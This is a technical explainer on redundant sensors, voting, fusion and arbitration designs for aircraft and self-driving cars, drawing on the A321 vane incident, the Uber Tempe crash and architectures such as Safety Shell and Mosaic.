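The flight computers compared each angle-of-attack reading with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed too much. Unless they had rejected one of the first two, they used only those two to control the aircraft. The computers also lower the nose when the angle of attack exceeds a safe limit, which falls as the aircraft gets faster. When the limit had fallen to 4.2°, the computers were still using a frozen reading of about 4.5°. As soon as the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, they pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not about to stall.

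The aircraft descended at up to about 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot pulled his sidestick three quarters of the way back. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. The computers rejected the working sensor about a minute after the nose went down, so they had already been using the two frozen values before they voted out the third.

Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the unit connected to the third sensor, which made no difference. The crew had to keep pulling on the stick for almost an hour, until they switched off the unit connected to the second sensor. This disabled the automatic protection, and they landed safely.

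The BFU's interim report does not establish why two vanes froze and the third did not. An examination found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain it. All three sensors had the same part number, so no difference in design protected them from a common cause of failure. The common cause was clearer in a fatal A320 crash near Perpignan in 2008. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two angle-of-attack sensors during a rinse three days earlier and froze in flight.

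A car with two cameras and one radar has the same weakness. If low sun blinds both cameras and they report an empty lane, they outvote the radar, which has correctly detected an obstacle. The arbiter can reduce this risk by counting both cameras as one vote, and by treating "nothing there" and "unable to see" as different answers, so that a blinded sensor abstains. On the A321, the frozen sensors kept returning plausible values instead of signalling a fault. Checking each sensor's history might have helped, because a reading that hardly changes for minutes while the aircraft climbs and accelerates is suspicious.

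### One fused picture or several separate ones

Before a vote, each sensor's software reduces its data to yes or no. An alternative is to feed the raw data from all the sensors into one network. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) distinguishes between information fusion, which merges information from several sources, and diverse redundancy, which uses different methods for the whole process from sensing to actuation.

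Fusion can use evidence that voting discards. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat produces a weak signal in each of three sensors, and each signal is five times as likely if someone is there as if nobody is. If each sensor's software reports an obstacle only when that ratio reaches 20, none of them reports one, so even the any-sensor rule misses the pedestrian. If the signals are independent, a network that receives all three could combine them into a ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and brake.

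But a single fused network is a possible common cause of failure, and it may rely on the wrong sensor. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) defines a fusion fault as choosing a wrong sensor output when a correct one was available. Such faults are hard to prove after a crash. Even if a simulated car avoids the collision once engineers change its fusion method, the original method may not have been the cause, because the change may also have altered the rest of the drive.

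This is why Mobileye keeps its camera subsystem separate from the one that uses radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each subsystem builds a full model of the surroundings and can drive a development car by itself. Mobileye contrasts this with complementary sensors, which each detect only certain elements of the scene, so the car needs all of them for a complete picture. Shortly after the 2018 Uber crash described below, Shashua wrote in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* (2018) that fusing the sensors "is good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety". Mobileye also argues that separate subsystems need far less test driving.

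The slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz support this position with a theorem about a simplified example. The correct answer is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The radar and the lidar each give the answer directly, but each has the wrong sign with probability ε. The camera gives three numbers that look random individually. Only their product gives the answer, and it also has the wrong sign with probability ε. The camera is therefore as accurate as the other two sensors but much harder to learn from.

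If engineers train a separate network for each of the three sensors and combine the outputs by vote, the error is of order ε². If they instead train a single network on all the inputs with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, the error stays at ε for a time of order *T*/ε, where *T* is the time needed to learn the camera task alone. When ε is 1 in 1,000, the vote makes about 3 errors in a million, while the single network keeps making 1 error in 1,000 for roughly 1,000 times as long as the camera task takes to learn.

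The delay occurs because the joint network learns to use the two easy sensors first. When they agree, they are almost always right. They disagree in a fraction of about 2ε of the examples, and a network that guesses in those cases is wrong half the time, for an overall error of ε. The camera can improve the result only in these rare examples, so only about 2 training examples in 1,000 help the network learn to use it. This is called the shortcut learning problem in the slides.

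The theorem describes a temporary delay. Engineers can shorten it by training the camera part of the network separately before joining the parts, or by randomly hiding the radar and lidar data during training so that the network has to use the camera. The example also leaves out the main advantage of fusion, which is combining weak signals. Each sensor in the example gives only a yes or no, and all are equally reliable, so a majority vote is already the best possible rule.

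The theorem also assumes that errors are independent. If 1% of the errors had a common cause, the vote would make about 13 errors in a million instead of 3, which is still almost 80 times better than one sensor. The theorem is a good argument against training everything jointly from scratch, but a weak one against fusion in general. A car can also run a fused channel alongside a separate one. Mobileye itself treats its end-to-end output as an additional, less reliable component.

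### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla avoids disagreements between types of sensor by using only cameras. It had begun removing radar from its cars by May 2021, according to Newsio (2025). That year, its chief executive Elon Musk argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cars should be able to drive with cameras and artificial ones. Contrary Research, which quotes his statement, says cost is another reason and cites a 2024 estimate that Tesla's sensors cost $400 per car.

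Electrek (2025) reports that Musk made a stronger claim in August 2025, that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". He asked which one wins if they disagree with the cameras. He was replying to Uber's chief executive, who had said that solid-state lidar costs $500 and favoured combining it with cameras and radar, according to Teslarati. Musk also said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. Electrek writes that Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep them.

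The comparison with human drivers suggests that cameras can be enough in principle. It doesn't show that today's cameras and networks match human eyes and brains, or that it's acceptable for a self-driving car to miss what people miss in fog and darkness.

Musk's question about which sensor wins is fair when there are only two, because two sensors that disagree can't form a majority. Some systems avoid the question by defaulting to a safe state. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway signalling that runs two programs side by side and turns the signals red if their results differ. A car at 25 m/s has no equivalent of a red signal, so its arbiter has to weigh the two reports.

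With the error rates in the table, the camera misses obstacles ten times as often as the radar raises false alarms. A report from the radar alone is therefore ten times more likely if there is an obstacle than if there isn't, so the arbiter should take it seriously. If a poor radar instead raised a false alarm in 1 decision in 100, a report from it alone would be ten times more likely with an empty lane than with an obstacle, and the arbiter should usually follow the camera. If the car braked whenever either sensor reported an obstacle, adding this radar would raise the car's false alarm rate about a hundredfold. Removing the radar could then make the car safer, as Musk says it did at Tesla.

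That argument counts against a poor sensor or a poor rule, not against radar and lidar in general. An arbiter that ignored the radar would brake exactly as a camera-only car does, so a well-designed rule can perform at least as well with the extra sensor, though the sensor adds cost and computing. Removing the radar ends the disagreement, but it also leaves the car unable to detect anything the camera misses.

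Waymo, which operates robotaxis, combines all three types of sensor. Mathews (2025) reports in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that the company still considers this the safest way to run a robotaxi service at scale. At a conference that August, its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai showed two cases in which lidar detected pedestrians about to step into the road before the cameras registered a threat, according to *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026). Waymo chose these examples, so they show that lidar can detect a hazard first but not how often it does. Futurism points out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel, though Musk had also claimed that its cars can't drive on highways because of sensor contention.

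The disagreement continued in August 2026, when Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov questioned whether cameras alone could support full autonomy (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*). Crash statistics from the two companies can't easily settle it, because their cars also differ in software, where they drive and how much a human supervises them.

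In March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, to an engineering analysis. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. The NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or other airborne obstructions degrade the cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver. This matters especially in a camera-only car, which has no other type of sensor to reveal what the cameras have missed. The investigation does not itself establish that the cameras caused the crashes.

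Musk has since acknowledged that detecting objects in low light, such as cats in the dark, is still one of the main obstacles to longer night-time hours for Tesla's robotaxis, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. The service in Austin closes at 23:00. The article also reports that a cat died under a Waymo car, even though the car has lidar and radar.

Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, writes that neither Tesla's cars nor those that combine several sensor types reliably recognise unusual scenes. Because unfamiliar scenes can cause several learned systems to fail at once, *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes a monitor that detects scenes outside the training data and switches the car to its non-AI perception path.

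### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had lidar, radar and cameras. According to the report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. The software therefore registered early that something was there, but it kept changing how it classified the object.

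| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
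| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated Herzberg as stationary, or assumed she was travelling along a lane as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. The earlier positions could have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

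At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company worried that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 m in that second. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, received no alert when the delay began.

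After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard. It was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, and otherwise to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached the same spot at about 17 mph (28 km/h). This estimate ignores the time brakes need to build force, so the real speed would have been higher.

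The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which was designed to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize between two braking commands. In Volvo's simulation, the emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates the benefit.

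The crash does not clearly support Shashua's objection to fusion. Uber's software fused its sensors, but the recorded failures came from changing classifications, lost tracking history and restrictions on braking. A separate camera system might have detected Herzberg too late to prevent the collision, because she became visible in the car's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. Mobileye's software, which Shashua's team ran on a poor copy of the video released by the police, detected her about one second before impact.

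Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The company also changed the emergency rule so that the car now brakes as hard as its limit allows, even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

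## Choosing one plan when several channels each propose their own

Majority vote gives no answer when every channel proposes something different. Suppose in the running example one channel plans to pass the obstacle on the left, another plans to pass it on the right, and a third, which has missed the obstacle, plans to drive straight on. Mobileye uses these three directions to show that a majority of three is well defined only for yes-or-no decisions. Two of the three plans are safe and the car needs only one of them, but counting votes doesn't reveal which two are safe.

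Voting on plans also requires a definition of agreement, because channels with different software rarely produce exactly the same trajectory. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models a car with three complete channels and two identical voters. Two plans count as agreeing if they are similar enough, and the voters then pass one of them on. If no two plans agree, the voters output nothing and the car carries out a stop it has prepared in advance. In the running example, it would stop in its lane even though two channels had found a way past.

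A looser definition of agreement can be worse. At the obstacle, the three plans put the car 2.5 m to the left, in the middle, and 2.5 m to the right. If the voters accept differences of up to 0.5 m, no plans agree. If they accept up to 3 m, the plan to drive straight on agrees with both of the others, which are 5 m apart and so don't agree with each other. Voters that picked the plan with the most support would then steer the car into the obstacle.

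### A fixed order of priority

A designer can instead rank the channels in advance, so the car follows the highest-ranked one that works. The BMW design in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* does this with state machines, small programs that are always in one of a few defined states. When automated driving starts, the main channel's state machines switch to "Active" and the fallback channel's stay in "Ready". The ranking partly follows from the hardware, since only the main channel includes the drive unit.

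Ranking the channels immediately resolves the conflict between left, right and straight on, but it doesn't compare their plans. If the top-ranked channel missed the obstacle, the car hits it, even though two lower-ranked channels detected it. The car switches channels only after the top-ranked one is found to have failed, and in designs of this type, each channel diagnoses itself. Self-diagnosis can reveal a dead sensor or a crashed computer, but it may not reveal that a channel has failed to recognise an obstacle.

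Failures of that second sort seem to be more common. *The Safety Shell* cites an analysis of test drives in which the automation disengaged. Faults accounted for 14% of the disengagements and functional insufficiencies for 69%. A functional insufficiency is a design limitation that certain circumstances expose. For example, a detector may miss partly hidden pedestrians even though every component works as built.

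A car can also rank commands instead of channels. Under a "strongest braking request wins" rule, it follows whichever channel demands the hardest braking. A channel that has missed an obstacle then can't overrule one that has detected it. But a false alarm in any channel is enough to stop the car, as with the any-sensor rule, and braking isn't always the safest response. Suppose the obstacle is 30 m ahead, two channels plan to swerve and the third plans to brake at 8 m/s². The car needs 39 m to stop from 25 m/s, so it would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). Either swerve would need only about 3.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration to move the car 2.5 m in time.

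An aviation accident shows what can happen when the order of priority between instructions is unclear. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller ordered the Tupolev to descend, and seconds later its automatic collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed their own collision-avoidance system, which had also commanded a descent. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The rules and manuals of the time partly contradicted each other about which instruction came first. The International Civil Aviation Organization later specified that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with the controller.

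The controller's order could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. It failed because the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems coordinate their commands, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, and the controller did not know what they had commanded. That is a good reason to rank the systems' coordinated commands above the controller's. There is a similar reason to design a self-driving car to rank a complete plan above a single command from a module that has no information about the rest of the plan.

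### A guardian between two channels

Mobileye proposes a design called primary–guardian–fallback for decisions with more than two options. The primary and the fallback are complete driving systems that each produce a trajectory. The guardian only judges whether the primary's trajectory is safe and feasible. If the guardian accepts that trajectory, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback's trajectory.

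If the primary in the running example plans to drive straight on, the guardian should reject the plan, and the car passes the obstacle on whichever side the fallback has chosen. If the primary plans to pass on the right, the guardian should accept the plan, even though the fallback would have gone left. The design therefore needs no method for deciding whether left or right is better.

For yes-or-no decisions, the result is the same as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, a car decides whether to brake using its camera as the primary, its radar as the guardian and its lidar as the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, they form a majority. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which has to agree with one of them.

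The failure probability is also the same, under some assumptions. Suppose the primary and the fallback each produce an unsafe plan with probability ε, the guardian judges the primary's plan wrongly with probability ε, and all these errors are independent. The car then follows an unsafe plan in three cases:

| Primary's plan | Guardian | Fallback's plan | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Wrongly accepts | Not used | ε² |
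| Unsafe | Correctly rejects | Unsafe | ε²(1 − ε) |
| Safe | Wrongly rejects | Unsafe | ε²(1 − ε) |

The total is ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε), or 3ε² − 2ε³. This equals the failure probability of a majority vote, so both designs fail about 3 times in a million if ε is 1 in 1,000.

Whether three in a million is a good result depends on what ε measures. If it were the probability of a new, independent error in each 100-millisecond cycle, the car would follow an unsafe plan about once every nine hours. Failures would be far less frequent if ε were the probability of mishandling a rare hazard.

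The formula for unequal error rates shows why engineers find such designs attractive. Werling and colleagues illustrate it with three sensors and a majority vote. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If *a*, *b* and *c* are these rates, the vote fails with probability *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*, or about 11 in a million. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to justify the same estimate.

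This hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which the 1,000 encounters can hardly confirm. If a shared cause made the system fail once in 100,000 encounters, the test would have only about a 1% chance of including such a failure.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* allows for some dependence between failures. If any two of three subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as they would independently, and each fails with probability *p*, a majority vote fails with probability at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to primary–guardian–fallback, which also fails only when at least two of its parts are wrong. In the earlier example, where 1% of each sensor's misses had a shared cause, *c* is about 11, so the limit is 33 in a million. The actual failure rate is 13 in a million. Using the limit requires an estimate of *c*, which is the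 hardest quantity to measure.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation uses a single error rate for the guardian, but the guardian can either accept an unsafe plan or reject a safe one. Suppose it accepts 1 in 1,000 unsafe plans and rejects 1 in 100 safe ones, while the primary and the fallback still each fail 1 time in 1,000. The system then fails about 12 times in a million instead of 3. Rejecting more safe plans makes the car less safe because each wrong rejection hands control to a fallback that nothing checks.

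The missing check matters most when the primary fails for more than a moment. The car then depends on the fallback alone, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. The rate may be even higher, because a scene that was hard for the primary may also be hard for the fallback.

One of the designs that Drago and colleagues model closes this gap by checking both plans. Its main system drives, its fallback system constantly prepares a manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and its monitoring system compares both plans with its own model of the surroundings. Two identical decision units select the plan and send the plans they received back to the monitoring system. It can then detect whether a faulty channel sent the monitoring system a safe plan and the decision units a different one. If the fallback system fails, the main system abandons the trip and produces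 only minimal risk manoeuvres.

Switching between two safe plans can also be dangerous. Suppose the car has already moved 1.25 m to the right when the guardian wrongly rejects the primary's plan, and the fallback plans to pass on the left. With a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², the car would need about half a second to cover the remaining 0.75 m to the safe region on the right. The safe region on the left is 3.25 m away and would take more than a second to reach, even ignoring the car's existing movement to the right. At 25 m/s, the car travels over 13 m further down the road in the extra time. The formula counts this case as a success because the fallback's plan was safe by itself.

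A low average failure rate can also hide a hazard that the car mishandles every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) accept this point in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. They require a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risks. They also require the company to be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

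### Choosing by the time left to brake

A guardian gives the arbiter only a yes or a no, which doesn't indicate how urgent a problem is. The Safety Shell measures urgency by how long the car could keep following its current plan and still avoid danger by braking.

Each channel in this design has its own model of the surroundings and its own planner. In every cycle, the arbiter tests each channel's plan against each channel's model, so three channels require nine tests. For every moment of a plan, it multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results. It approximates the probabilities from measures such as the time to collision. The severity of hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian rises from 1 at low speed to 2 at high speed.

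A risk of 0.25 or more counts as unreasonable, even if only one channel's model predicts it. For a single possible collision, the threshold corresponds to a probability between 12.5% and 25%, depending on the speed. *The Safety Shell* acknowledges that the threshold approximates the experimenter's feeling of what is unreasonable.

The arbiter then calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how much longer the car can follow the plan before emergency braking would come too late. In the simulations, a plan counted as safe if this time was at least 1.9 seconds, and the car braked at 0.4 seconds if no channel offered a suitable alternative. Between these limits, the arbiter can switch to another channel or wait for the current one to correct its plan.

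Each channel has a "consideration time" that determines when it may take over from a channel whose plan has become risky. Preferred channels have longer times, so the arbiter considers them earlier. Channels that continue the trip generally rank above those that stop the car.

The proposed starting value comes from comparing braking distances. From 20 m/s, a car stops in 57 m if it brakes at 3.5 m/s² and in 25 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². To brake at the gentler rate, a channel has to take control 32 m before the last possible braking point, or 1.6 seconds before it at that speed. Designers can shorten this time for a channel that is prone to false alarms.

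The simulations used consideration times of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds for the three channels. In the running example, suppose channel 1 plans to drive straight on, channel 2 plans to pass on the left, and channel 3 plans to pass on the right. Suppose also that the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the arbiter looks four seconds ahead. The following table ignores the car's length and counts only an actual collision as unreasonable risk.

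| Distance to the obstacle | Time left before the car must brake | What the arbiter does |
|---|---|---|
| More than 87 m | More than 1.9 s | Keeps channel 1, whose plan still counts as safe |
| 87 to 77 m | 1.9 to 1.5 s | Keeps channel 1 and waits for it to correct its plan |
| 77 m | 1.5 s | Switches to channel 2 and passes on the left |
| 64 m | 1.0 s | Would switch to channel 3 if channel 2 had no safe plan |
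| 49 m | 0.4 s | Would brake as hard as possible if neither had a safe plan |

The choice between left and right therefore depends on the order the designers set in advance, as it would under fixed priority. But a plan must also pass the tests against every channel's model before the arbiter can switch to it.

One simulated test shows how the waiting rule works. A pedestrian was about to cross the road, but channel 1 placed him too far from it. Channel 2 placed him correctly and predicted a collision. With 1.6 seconds left before the predicted collision, the arbiter kept channel 1, because channel 2's consideration time was 1.5 seconds. The car switched to channel 2 in the next cycle, a tenth of a second later, when that limit was reached. If channel 2 had been wrong about the pedestrian, the wait would have given it a chance to correct itself.

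The arbiter can return to a more preferred channel once that channel's plan is safe again, but in the simulations it had to wait at least two seconds after the last switch. Switches for safety have no such delay. The design can also shorten a channel's consideration time if its recent plans have often been risky. The experimenters turned this feature off because their scenarios were too short for it, so the simulations did not test it.

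### How the Safety Shell compared with other designs

The experimenters compared the Safety Shell with four other designs at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. One had a single channel with no check. A second added a simple safety channel that tested each plan and stopped the car if it found a danger. A third limited the main planner to space that both the main and the safety perception classified as free. The fourth tested a single planner's output against three models of the surroundings and restricted its commands if any of them showed a danger.

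The table gives the results for missed objects. A car "completed the trip" if it reached its goal within a reasonable time.

| Design | Collisions, one channel misses the object | Trips completed | Collisions, two channels miss it | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Main channel and safety channel | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planner limited to space both consider free | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
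| One planner, three models | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The design with one planner and three models was as safe as the three-channel Safety Shell, but the Safety Shell was better at continuing the trip. If a pedestrian was walking in the lane and the single planner's plan failed, the car could only stop behind him, while another channel in the Safety Shell could drive around him.

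The Safety Shell had a similar advantage with false alarms. When one channel falsely detected a pedestrian in the lane ahead, two of the other designs braked at 8 m/s². The Safety Shell braked at an average peak of 0.2 m/s², because even the mistaken channel could plan a route around the imaginary pedestrian. The design that limited its planner to jointly free space did almost as well, at 0.6 m/s².

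In another test, channel 1 missed a pedestrian ahead and channel 2 missed a car in the next lane. Each channel's plan therefore looked dangerous in the other's model. The two-channel Safety Shell braked hard, let the car in the next lane pass, and then overtook the pedestrian. It avoided a collision, but the planner restricted to jointly free space handled the situation more smoothly because it combined the two channels' incomplete pictures before planning.

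The collision figures depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the tests. Whenever two channels failed, the experimenters left the third unaffected, so the three-channel designs always had a correct model available. They also gave the safety channels' models the same abilities as the main channel's, and acknowledge that this probably makes the simpler designs look better than they are. They warn against extending the results to real traffic. They also know of no method for measuring how different two channels are.

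Two weaknesses remain even if the channels work as intended. On a crowded street, the models may together rule out every plan, leaving the car unable to move. And if every option is dangerous, including emergency braking, the arbiter doesn't look for the least harmful one.

### Combining a rule-based and a learned planner

An arbitration graph arranges behaviours and arbiters in a tree. Each behaviour sits at the end of a branch and proposes a command when its conditions are met. Arbiters higher up choose between the proposals by priority, a cost function or another rule. Researchers first developed the method for robot football. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine two planners for self-driving cars.

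One planner, PDM-Closed, follows hand-written rules. It combines five speeds with three sideways positions to generate 15 candidate trajectories, simulates them and selects the best. The other, FlowDrive*, generates trajectories with a learned network and then refines them. Both planners use the same description of the surroundings, so they are not separate channels, and their conflicts are only about what the car should do.

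In each cycle, Mosaic first applies the same checker to both plans. The checker rejects a plan if the car would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction. An arbiter then scores the remaining plans and selects the higher-scoring one. If the checker rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The score is a product, so a zero for any safety component, for example because the car drives too far against traffic, makes the whole score zero. Among plans that avoid this, the arbiter uses a weighted average with a weight of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. It can therefore give up some safety margin for faster progress. If two plans get full marks for comfort, one with 1.0 for time to collision and 0.6 for progress scores 0.86, while one with 0.8 for time to collision and 1.0 for progress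 scores 0.90 and wins. The 0.8 means the car would collide in 2.4 seconds if it held its current speed and direction.

Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic on nuPlan, a benchmark in which planners drive through simulated versions of recorded traffic scenes. The figures below cover 1,118 scenarios in which the other vehicles react to the car. In each scenario, a planner scores zero if it fails seriously and up to 100 otherwise.

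| Configuration | Average score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with zero points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive* with its original check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the new check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with the new check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic: both planners with the new check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

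Mosaic, which chooses between two planners and uses a new check, had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each original planner. Choosing between planners did not measurably contribute to this reduction, because either planner alone did about as well with the new check. The new check is stricter than the planners' original ones, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². Without any check, choosing between the two planners led to 40 collisions.

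Choosing between planners improved the driving. Compared with FlowDrive* and the new check, it raised the average score by 0.81 points and cut the number of scenarios that scored zero from 23 to 17. It also reduced emergency braking, because one planner often had an acceptable plan when the checker rejected the other's. The gain doesn't seem to depend on finely tuned weights, since halving or doubling the weights for time to collision and progress never brought the score below 93.85.

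Having two planners helped less often than their separate failure rates would suggest. The checker rejected PDM-Closed's plan in 0.45% of cycles and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%. If these rejections had been independent, it would have rejected both plans in about 0.0017% of cycles, but it rejected both in 0.12%, about 70 times as often. Like sensors, planners that use very different methods can fail together in hard scenes, and the same checker also evaluates both of these planners.

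The largest improvement came on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios unlike those the planners were built for. Mosaic scored 54.10, 22.8% more than FlowDrive*'s 44.05. Part of this gain came from choosing the better planner for each situation, since PDM-Closed was better in dense traffic and FlowDrive* with jaywalking pedestrians. An arbiter that always used the better planner for each type of scenario would have scored about 49.6.

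Most of the remaining gain came from ten scenarios with crashed cars in the road. Each planner alone scored zero in all ten, while Mosaic averaged 29.80. Switching between the planners during a drive can evidently solve problems that neither can solve by itself. But as few as three successful runs could produce that average, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Switching between planners can also lower performance. In 4 of the 14 scenario types on nuPlan, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points lower than the better of its two planners. The arbiter chooses again in every cycle, and Le Large and colleagues attribute the lower scores to occasional switches to the weaker planner's proposal.

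### What one faulty part can do

Designs with several channels still depend on the component that chooses between them. The voting and monitoring designs described by Drago and colleagues use two identical units to make that choice, each simple enough for engineers to verify completely. In the model, these units can go silent but never make a wrong choice. This assumption is reasonable for a voter that compares three plans, but harder to justify for an arbiter like the Safety Shell's, which has to predict risks and plan an emergency manoeuvre.

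In 2021, The Autonomous, a network initiated by the technology company TTTech Auto, set up an industry working group that compared the options more broadly. Fraunhofer IKS's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that the group judged designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and how well they cope with functional insufficiencies. The group considered designs with a main channel, a checker and a fallback the most suitable, partly because they make it easier to divide safety requirements between components. Its judgements were qualitative, and it named sufficient independence between subsystems as a key challenge in building any such design.

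The table assumes that the arbiter itself works correctly.

| Design | Channels | What the parts must guarantee | Can one faulty part defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Two or more | The top-ranked channel notices its own failures. | Yes, if the top-ranked channel plans a collision without noticing. |
| Majority vote | Three | At least two channels produce safe plans that are similar enough to agree. | Not while the other two agree. If they have gone silent, the car follows the remaining channel even if it is wrong. |
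| Primary–guardian–fallback | Two, plus a guardian | The guardian judges plans correctly, and the fallback can take over at any moment. | Not while the other two parts work and the switch comes in time. |
| Safety Shell | Two or more | At least one channel detects each hazard, and at least one has a safe plan or emergency braking is enough. | One channel's miss can't if another detects the hazard. One channel's false alarms can block every plan and stop the car. |
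| Mosaic | Two planners with shared perception | The shared perception and the checker are correct. | Yes, if the perception misses an obstacle or the checker accepts a collision. |

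## Checking a plan before the car carries it out

Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose a planner chooses one of five steering angles and one of five accelerations every half second. Over five seconds, this gives 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, trajectories. Planners can't evaluate them all, so they rely on random sampling, learned networks and other shortcuts that engineers find hard to verify.

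Checking one trajectory is a short, fixed calculation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Safety architecture for autonomous vehicles*, a patent first filed in 2016, describes a checker that lays the trajectory over a grid map whose cells are either free or blocked. The checker rejects the trajectory if the car would cover any blocked cell. If the cells are 20 cm wide, a car 5 m long and 2 m wide covers 250 of them, so checking every covered cell at each of 50 points along the trajectory takes 12,500 lookups.

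The planner can be as complex as its designers like, and nobody has to trust it, because a small checker must approve every plan. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, uses the operating-system kernel seL4 to show why the checker should be small. Proving the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines correct took engineers about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

### From Simplex to a safety gate behind each stage

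The computer scientist Lui Sha built this division into the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-wrote, describes how it works. A high-performance controller and a simpler safety controller run side by side, and each can do the whole job. A small decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the safety controller before that state becomes unsafe.

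The switch has to happen while the safety controller can still rescue the system. Chow and colleagues call the set of states in which it can do so the recovery region. In the running example, a safety controller that brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² needs 39 m to stop the car, so the recovery region ends 39 m before the obstacle. A decision module that runs every 100 milliseconds has to switch at least 2.5 m earlier, or the car may leave the region between two checks.

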